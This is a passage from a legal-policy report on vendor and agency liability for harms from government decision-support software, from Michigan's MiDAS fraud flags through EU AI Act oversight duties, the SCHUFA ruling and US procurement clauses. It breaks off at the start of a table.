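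Some of the evidence favored CSG, which had advised the agency to make clear in the questionnaire's title that the inquiry was about fraud. The agency didn't do so. Lawson found FAST's argument stronger than CSG's, because FAST may have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had promised that its system would comply with state and federal law, and witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the forms. Lawson left those questions for a jury.

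Lawson relied partly on an earlier case in which a man sued a probation department after a judge followed its recommendation and ordered him to attend Alcoholics Anonymous meetings with religious content. The department was liable even though the judge had made the decision, because judges naturally follow such advice without investigating it themselves. By the same reasoning, if officials predictably adopt a decision-support system's output without much checking, their approval may not relieve the vendor of responsibility.

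FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson rejected this too, because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims, and the right to proper notice was well established. Private companies can't usually invoke qualified immunity, so the claims against FAST and CSG remained after the appeals court had released the last two officials from the case.

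No jury heard the claims. The plaintiffs dropped them in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*) and settled for $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). Lawson's rulings therefore show that a vendor's defence that a human made the decision can fail before trial, but they do not show that these vendors were liable.

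### Who paid for MiDAS

| Who paid | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| State of Michigan | $20.8 million by August 2017 | Payments to people it had wrongly accused |
| State of Michigan | $20 million | The *Bauserman* settlement, for about 3,000 people |
| FAST and CSG | $180,000 | The settlement with four people in *Cahoo* |
| The two remaining officials | No damages | The appeals court granted them immunity |

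The vendors' settlement was less than 1% of the state's settlement in *Bauserman*. The vendors paid more per person, an average of $45,000 compared with less than $7,000, before any legal fees. Their total was smaller mainly because they had to settle with only four people. Lawson had refused to let the *Cahoo* plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused.

The *Bauserman* settlement didn't cover everyone either. The agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants had to give notice of their claims within six months of losing their property, which excluded many of them. The settlement repaid those who qualified more than 100% of what the agency had taken (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System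 Finally Settled*, 2024).

Michigan's taxpayers paid for most of this. The legislature set aside the $20 million from public funds, as SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reported. The state also said in 2022 that it would spend $78 million to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

### Negligence

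Someone who can't show that a vendor acted for the state can still sue the vendor under ordinary tort law, which covers private wrongs. In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the vendor owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. Vendors will usually respond that an operator's decision came between the software and the harm.

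That defence works best if the operator did something the vendor could not reasonably have expected. It would be fairly strong in Robert Dillon's case, where the investigator allegedly left out evidence that pointed to someone else. It is weaker when an operator makes a common mistake, such as trusting a high score. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, for decades, so a vendor will struggle to call it unforeseeable. If the vendor advertises how much reviewing time its product saves, the plaintiff can also cite that as evidence that the vendor expected quick approvals.

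The defence can save a vendor money even when it only partly succeeds, because most states let juries divide fault. Suppose a wrongful arrest causes $1 million of harm, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the police and 30% to the vendor. Some states would let the injured person collect the full amount from the vendor. In others the vendor would owe only $300,000, and if the police had immunity, nobody would pay the remaining $700,000.

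Many states also don't allow people to sue a company for negligence over a purely financial loss if they have no contract with it. This matters for benefit systems because a claimant who loses six weeks of benefits may not be able to prove any other kind of harm. A student whom police handcuff after a false gun alert, by contrast, has suffered more than a financial loss.

### Product liability

Under product liability law, a vendor can be liable for selling a defective product even if the vendor was careful. Courts have traditionally applied this law to physical objects, so it fits a weapons scanner better than a fraud score.

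New Jersey judges used a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation that developed it after a man released from jail allegedly murdered her son. In 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Rodgers v. Christie* that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was not a tangible object or anything similar and the foundation had not distributed it commercially. A company that sells its scores does distribute them commercially, but it could still argue that they are not tangible objects or anything similar.

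Some courts now take a broader view. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a confusing screen that hides a cancelled alert could be a product defect even if the alert is only information.

A plaintiff who gets past this obstacle can argue that the design was defective, but in many states must then show that a reasonable alternative existed. For a face-search product, the alternative might be a version that attaches the other candidates to every result. The defence that a human made the decision is weaker against this claim, because designers are supposed to allow for foreseeable misuse. The plaintiff can also argue that the vendor failed to warn, as Antonyous Henin does in his suit against Omnilert. The vendor may reply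 that it warned the agency and could reasonably expect the agency to inform its staff, and this defence could succeed even if the agency never passed the warning on.

### When the government wrote the specifications

Vendors to the federal government may have an additional defence, which comes from a lawsuit over a helicopter crash. David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, survived when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

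In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence exists because the government sometimes accepts a risk in exchange for a military advantage, and lawsuits against suppliers would let juries overrule that choice. It would suit a company that built targeting software to a specification in which the Pentagon had set the acceptable error rate, but it suits standard products less well. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, where nobody can say that the government wanted that particular hatch.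 Similarly, a federal agency that buys ordinary face-recognition software has probably not deliberately chosen its default threshold.

The *Boyle* defense protects federal interests, so it doesn't automatically cover sales to a city or a school district. The defense also depends on what the government approved before anyone used the equipment. A human operator's later decision to follow an alert doesn't satisfy any of the defense's three conditions.

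### Treating the vendor as an agent: *Mobley v. Workday*

The most successful recent legal theory for suing a software vendor comes from employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's applicant-screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

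Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in California, accepted that Workday could be an agent if employers had given it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed* notes that the ruling depended heavily on how much decision-making the software did. Lin contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet company, which would not be liable if an employer used its product to filter out everyone over forty, because the employer would have chosen the rule. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those alleging that the software had a disproportionate effect on protected groups.

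Some products only recommend candidates, and a recruiter makes the choice. Chang argues that the vendor should still count as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations. Under this test, a court would look at what the recruiter actually did rather than what the contract required. But lawyers seem to think the difference between recommending and deciding matters. When applicants sued another hiring vendor, Eightfold, in January 2026, they used consumer reporting laws instead of the agency theory, and Chang connects this choice to the fact that Eightfold only makes recommendations.

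Mobley has not yet proved discrimination. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide group action, but that step has a low legal bar (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). In June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July 2026, while the two sides were still gathering evidence, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

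Gathering that evidence has been difficult. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results. Other vendors could also run their most revealing tests through their lawyers. Plaintiffs would then have to measure a system's errors themselves.

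The case concerns private employers, so it doesn't settle much about police forces or benefit offices. Its theory might help someone who applied for a city job, because federal discrimination law also covers many public employers. But someone the police wrongly arrested can't rely on the words "any agent", because section 1983 doesn't contain them.

### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to agencies and operators as well as vendors.

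AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but it doesn't create a new right to sue or make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was partly at fault. A vendor can therefore still blame the detective who used its system, and that defence is far more useful to vendors that sell to governments than blaming the AI would be.

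Courts were already unreceptive to the first defence. When FAST argued that it wasn't liable because MiDAS was not a "person", Lawson quoted the Sixth Circuit's remark that "MiDAS did not create itself". The California law may become more useful as agencies let software act without review, because vendors will then have no operator to blame.

### Proposals for reform

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies can use the human in the loop as a shield against liability, even when that person has no real ability to spot a malfunction. Tschider would shift liability to the people outside the loop who design, test and manage the system, by combining regulation with a right for injured people to sue. This would have suited MiDAS, whose worst mistakes were in the rules and forms that people had chosen before any claimant received a questionnaire. Some of those people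 worked for the agency, however, so the proposal would not move all the blame to the vendors.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a person might have in an automated decision, such as correcting errors, slowing the process down, showing respect for the people affected or taking responsibility for the outcome. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend and to give the person what that role requires. Specifying the role could help a court decide whether a reviewer broke the causal link between a vendor and the harm. If a company gave a caseworker only a score, it could hardly claim that the caseworker was there to correct it. But specifying the role doesn't settle how much each party should pay.

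The most detailed proposal about negligence comes from Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. It builds on a formula by the American judge Learned Hand:

a party is negligent if B < P × L

B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a gun-detection vendor could make cancelled alerts impossible to open at a cost of $100,000 a year. If this lowered the yearly chance of a police shooting causing $10 million in losses by two percentage points, it would prevent an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The vendor would be negligent to leave it out, because it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

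Htin points out that the formula doesn't work for a reviewer who can't check the output at all, since no amount of effort would be enough. Htin would therefore give the agency and the developer specific duties. The agency would have to design the work so that people can realistically notice errors, and train them for failures. The developer would have to show that its system was robust. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures.

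Htin proposes that courts presume a developer was negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer followed a recognised risk-management standard. European product liability law also eases the burden of proof in some complex cases. Htin's presumption would help people who can't see inside a complex model, but it would have done little for MiDAS's victims, because anyone who read the system's rules could explain its errors. The exception for following a standard is also risky because a company can document its risk management carefully and still sell an inaccurate product, so courts would need to look at error rates too.

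Even under a better liability rule, suing a vendor would be expensive. *Cahoo* lasted nearly seven years, and few lawyers would take such a case for someone who had lost $2,000. Most people with small losses will get nothing from a right to sue the vendor unless they can sue together or a regulator can recover money for them.

### The case against wider liability

Vendors can object that more liability would raise prices and keep useful tools off the market. Htin makes a similar argument against strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Htin writes that strict liability would act as an "onerous tax on innovation" and could discourage developers from releasing open-source systems that others might misuse.

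The effect on prices may be manageable for a company with many customers. If a vendor with 500 agencies expected to pay $2 million a year in claims, it could cover them by charging each agency $4,000 more a year. That would add about 14% to a subscription at the price North Port will pay Clearview in its second year. A small company with ten customers would have to charge each one $200,000 more to cover the same claims, or find an insurer willing to take the risk. Wider liability could therefore favour large vendors.

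Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as employers' agents for decades without collapsing, and that vendors and customers can share the cost by contract. The comparison is reasonable for hiring software but less convincing for emergency tools, because their vendors don't collect the full value of what they provide. A gunshot-detection company gets no payment from a wounded man whom an ambulance reaches in time, but under strict liability it might owe damages to a man police stopped after its system mistook a firecracker for a gunshot. The company could respond by withholding more of its doubtful alerts, including some for real shootings. Negligence law handles this better, since the company would have to pay only if it had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

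## European rules on duties and liability

European Union law sets out some of a vendor's duties to the public in advance, whereas in the United States those duties often become clear only after someone has sued. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for how companies design "high-risk" AI systems and how agencies use them. Other EU laws cover automated decisions about individuals and compensation for harm from defective products.

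The Act's list of high-risk uses includes face recognition and systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. A school's gun detector is probably not on the list, and the Act doesn't cover military systems at all.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

The provider, roughly the vendor, must describe the product honestly. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions what that level is and which metric was used. Under *Article 13* in the same edition, the instructions must also explain what could lower the accuracy, which risks could arise from foreseeable misuse and, "when appropriate", how well the system works for particular groups of people. Vendors refused to give some American cities performance figures by group. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy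 and doesn't specify the metric, so a vendor might still declare 99.9% overall accuracy for a detector whose alerts are nearly always false.

The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that these overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

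Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition on camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate, and these authorities are the most likely to arrest or deport someone over a wrong match.

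Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, the deployer (roughly, the agency) must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and enough support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that following the instructions could put people at risk, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the regulator.

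Article 26 also bars police from taking legal action against someone based solely on a face match from recorded footage. This makes the restriction in the American "investigative lead only" notice legally binding in Europe, but it might not have prevented Robert Dillon's arrest, because the investigator also had a witness who had picked Dillon from a photo lineup.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an agency becomes a provider itself if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a benefit office that used a general chatbot to decide who qualifies for housing benefit would take over the provider's duties for that system from the chatbot's maker. Lawmakers spelled out in 2026 that the maker would still have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. But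 the maker has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service could be enough, and the agency would then have to meet a provider's duties without the maker's help.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that sells an agency a fraud-scoring system in November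 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before it has to comply.

### Testing the division on a fraud score

Suppose that, once the duties apply, a welfare agency buys a program that scores 100,000 claims a year for possible fraud. The vendor tested it on old claims, 20% of which were fraudulent. The program flagged 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, so 80% of its flags were correct. The vendor declares this share of correct flags in the instructions.

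Only 1,000 of the agency's own 100,000 claims, or 1%, are fraudulent. The program flags 800 of them, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims, so just 14% of its flags are correct. Two trained caseworkers check every flag before the agency stops a payment. Each has an hour a day for this over 220 working days, so together they have about four and a half minutes per flag.

| Subject | What the vendor owes | What the agency owes |
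|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tested figures, and the circumstances that could change them | Monitoring, in line with the instructions |
| Review | A design that lets caseworkers interpret, reject and reverse a score | Competent, trained caseworkers with authority and support |
| Instructions | A description of the oversight measures the agency needs | Use of the program as instructed |
| Claimants | No notice to them directly | Notice that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them |

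Because the agency is a public body, it would also have to assess in advance how the program could affect people's fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* includes this duty.

A regulator could fault the vendor over the 14%. Precision always falls when fraud is rarer than in the test files, so the vendor should have foreseen this and warned the agency. Responsibility for the caseworkers' results is harder to assign. The vendor has given caseworkers a way to reject a score, and the agency has assigned trained people, but it isn't clear that either had to check whether they can recognise an honest claim in four and a half minutes. The vendor can say that staffing is the agency's business, and Article 26 does preserve the agency's freedom to organise its own resources. The agency can reply that the instructions didn't mention a minimum time.

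A strict regulator could close this gap by deciding either that caseworkers with so little time lack the "necessary support" or that a system can't be "effectively overseen" if nobody has tested it with real reviewers. The agency could also settle the point in its contract with the vendor, and the EU offers model clauses for such contracts.

### Two readings of Article 14

On a demanding reading, Article 14 makes vendors responsible for poor design. The duty covers how a company builds its product, and it takes foreseeable misuse into account, so a vendor couldn't excuse a badly designed screen by blaming busy staff for trusting it. A vendor would struggle to defend a face-search tool that passed on one name and hid the other candidates, or a gun alert that still opened normally after someone had cancelled it. A provider that breaks the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide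 turnover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the provider build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A vendor's lawyer might read this as allowing the vendor to leave its software almost unchanged and write in the instructions that a trained caseworker must review every score. Because deployers have to follow the instructions, that review would become the agency's legal duty. The vendor only has to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, and a warning on the screen might be enough, even though the bias can persist despite such warnings.

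The lawyer's reading goes too far, because Article 14 requires suitable interface tools whatever the manual adds. The demanding reading probably overstates vendors' duties, because the article requires them to supply the means of oversight but doesn't expressly require them to show that the oversight works. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on these articles and could use them to ask vendors for evidence of how many errors reviewers catch. Without something like that, the vendor will be responsible for providing an override button, and the agency will be responsible for whether its staff use it well.

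### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to face solely automated decisions, but an organisation could seemingly get around this right by having an employee approve each output. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this workaround harder to use.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner refused to order SCHUFA to do more,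 so she went to court.

The right applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, and the CJEU considered the word "decision" broad enough to include a score. It found that the score had a significant effect because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it.

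The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from either company. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, because it would not officially have made a decision, and the bank could not give her one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU's judgment limits the defence that a human made the decision. A bank employee may have signed every refusal, but the CJEU looked at how often the score determined the outcome. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court had instead relied on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score, which would carry little weight under the CJEU's approach if people rarely used it.

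A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A welfare agency will normally need such a law. The law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side, and challenge the result.

It isn't clear how heavily an official must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. If an agency stops payments on 98 of every 100 flagged claims, a court would probably treat the score as the decision, but if it stops 60, the outcome is uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved. In another case, a company could present evidence that its customers often overrule the score.

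It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to vendors that sell to governments. SCHUFA calculated scores from its own data and was responsible for that data under the GDPR. Many vendors only supply a program that an agency runs on its own files, and the agency then usually has the main duties for both the score and the decision. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judgment is likely to affect many industries, including insurance and leasing. But police work comes under a separate EU law, so a suspect whom police find through face recognition can't simply cite the SCHUFA judgment.

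The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes an Austrian mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data had been used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm doesn't meet this standard, but explaining how different data would have changed the result can help. For example, a welfare agency might tell a claimant that her fraud score was 84, that it investigates anyone above 80, and that she would have scored 71 if it had recorded her new address.

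A company that calls its method a trade secret must now show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then balances the company's interests against the person's. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to find out how COMPAS had weighed his answers.

### Britain's test of human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

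The British Act doesn't specify how much human involvement is meaningful, though organisations must consider how far a decision rests on profiling. In its AI guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, warns against token reviews. It says reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh it against other information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could set a lower standard.

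The British test depends mainly on what the reviewer did, while the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment depended on how much the score influenced the result. A caseworker who studied each file for an hour but nearly always agreed with the score might pass the British test and fail the CJEU's. British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, which came after Brexit. An EU agency that fails the test normally needs a law that authorises its automated decisions, whereas a British agency that fails can often go ahead and leave the claimant to object.

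### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. It expressly includes software, so a European vendor couldn't use the argument that won the American case over New Jersey's risk score, where the judges required a product to be tangible or similar to something tangible. The directive covers products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the previous rules still apply to older ones.

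Anyone who suffers the harm can claim, whether or not they bought the product. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. The vendor's contract with the agency can't reduce what the vendor owes the injured person, so a disclaimer like Clearview's would be no defence against that person's claim.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that financial loss alone doesn't count. The table applies these limits to American cases as if the cases had happened in the EU under the new rules.

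| What happened | Would the harm count? |
|---|---|
| A scanner in Utica missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing | Yes, as a physical injury |
| Police in Baltimore County handcuffed teenagers after a false gun alert | Only if it caused an injury or medically recognised psychological damage |
| Detroit police held Robert Williams for about thirty hours after a wrong face match | Also only with such damage, since lost liberty isn't covered |
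| Michigan took money from people whom its software had wrongly accused of fraud | Not for the money alone |

Most wrong matches and fraud flags would therefore not lead to compensation under the directive unless they made someone ill. A benefit claimant may do better under the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for financial or emotional harm from a breach of data-protection law. The directive does not affect that right.

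A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the vendor presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it, so advertising can count against the vendor. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. That rule would help the students in Utica and Nashville, though one missed weapon wouldn't automatically prove a defect.

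Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the vendor disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many EU countries don't treat messages with their in-house lawyers as privileged. It may therefore be harder in Europe to keep test results out of a case by passing them through lawyers, as Workday did in California. The court must presume that the product is defective in any of these situations, unless the vendor proves otherwise:

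- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The presumption about safety rules could make Article 14 of the AI Act much more useful to claimants. If a court accepted that Article 14 is such a rule, they could show that the vendor had ignored it instead of proving a defect another way. But the AI Act's duties start almost a year later than the directive, so nobody can use this argument before December 2027.

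The directive also weakens the defence that an official's mistake caused the harm. A vendor's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else also contributed to the harm. Suppose police injure a man after a false alert, causing €1 million in losses, and are 70% to blame. In some American states the vendor would owe him only €300,000. Under the directive it would owe him the full €1 million, and could then try to recover a share from the police under national law. It could still escape liability by showing that its product had no defect and that the police alone were at fault.

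### Which countries have adopted it

Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. By August only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, according to Reed Smith and a summary by Covington (2025) updated on 17 August 2026. Twelve other countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some countries may have finished since then, but five days before the deadline Austria still had no government bill in parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

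If a country passes its law late, injured people generally can't enforce the EU directive directly against a private company, so they would have to rely on the older national rules or try to sue their government for the delay. The national versions will also differ. Covington notes that Finland's draft omits a defence that most other drafts keep, under which a company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could help a vendor whose model fails in a way that researchers had never seen.

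### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where the claimant has to prove fault. It would have covered agencies as well as vendors, and any harm that national law recognised, including financial loss and discrimination. Courts could have ordered either to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If a claimant proved that a vendor or agency had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

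The proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled some of the gaps that the Product Liability Directive leaves, especially for people who lose benefits. It would have done less about decision support, because its preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person assessed that advice before acting, on the theory that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human mistake. A claimant whom a program automatically accused of fraud could therefore have used the new rules, but a man whom police arrested after a detective had considered a face match probably could not have.

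European lawmakers are again debating AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an October 2026 interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison is fair for a system that acts by itself, but not for one that can cause harm only after an official approves its output. A new proposal would help far more of the people in these cases if it also covered officials who follow bad advice from software.

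## What governments demand when they buy

An agency can ask for test results before it signs a contract, whereas someone harmed by the system has to wait for the error, find out what caused it and then pay a lawyer. The agency can also ask for terms that a court would rarely order afterwards, such as a yearly test on the agency's own cases or a warning whenever the vendor changes the software. These demands can protect even people who would lose too little to sue, such as many of the claimants whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud.

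This power is greatest before the agency signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. It also depends on somebody reviewing the purchase.

### Purchases that nobody reviews

Many purchases get no such review. Johnson and colleagues found that US cities often acquire AI through small card payments, other governments' contracts or donations. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes another route that is harder to notice, in which an agency renews a broader technology contract and the product now includes AI. A benefit office could acquire a fraud score by renewing its case-management software, without anyone having asked how accurate the score is.

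The federation also analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of their provisions as boilerplate. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These shares are a rough guide to how well the contracts protect people, because one strong clause on error rates could protect them better than ten vague ones about fairness. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that forgets to ask for test results may wait years for another chance.

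Governments that buy through a shared contract rely on terms that one government negotiated for all of them. If that government leaves out a right to test, dozens of buyers may go without it. A good shared contract gives a small town a protection it could not have won alone.

### The White House memos

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos to federal agencies. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither memo binds city police forces or school districts, and both exempt national security systems.

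M-25-21 sets extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the operators, arrange suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal to a human. If the agency can't see the vendor's code or data, for instance because the vendor calls its method proprietary, it must still test the system another way, such as by feeding it cases and checking the answers.

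The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. A benefit office could decide that its caseworkers make the decisions and that a fraud score is only one input, in which case the safeguards would not apply. The EU's top court ruled out much of that reasoning in the SCHUFA case by asking how strongly a bank relied on the score. The memo also requires human oversight but does not set a standard for how many errors the humans must catch.

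An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system by finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency has to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. The limits on size and length matter because a project called a pilot can be large, as in Baltimore County, where the gun detection "pilot" was a plan to cover every school.

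Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the system. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory of its AI that listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact and already in use. Immigration officers use the app to identify people by photographing their faces. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had deployed it in May 2025 but had not finished its impact assessment or its monitoring plans. ICE still had time to meet the deadline, but an assessment finished after deployment can't inform the decision to deploy. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told lawmakers that officers could treat a match as definitive even if the person had a US birth certificate. If that account is right, the agency had dropped the warning that face-recognition vendors usually attach to their results.

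M-25-22 requires agencies to write some of these duties into contracts. For purchases that began after September 2025, agencies must secure terms that let them monitor a system's performance and risks and require the vendor to help with the high-impact safeguards. Vendors may not train their commercial models on non-public government data without consent. But the memo lets each agency word most of the terms, and an affected person generally can't sue to enforce a White House memo.

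### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy, so its standard terms affect many purchases besides its own. Early in 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would have applied to all kinds of AI capabilities. After two rounds of comments, the final version covers only large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

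GSA issued the clause in September as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies before the formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the narrower clause applies when an LLM is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It covers chatbots, AI agents and document tools that contain an LLM. It would cover a program that summarises a claimant's file for a caseworker, but not a face search, a gunshot detector or an ordinary fraud score. Federal buyers of systems outside the clause have only the White House memos and whatever terms they negotiate themselves.

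The table sets out the main duties, as Will and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describe them.

| Subject | What the contractor owes | What limits the duty |
|---|---|---|
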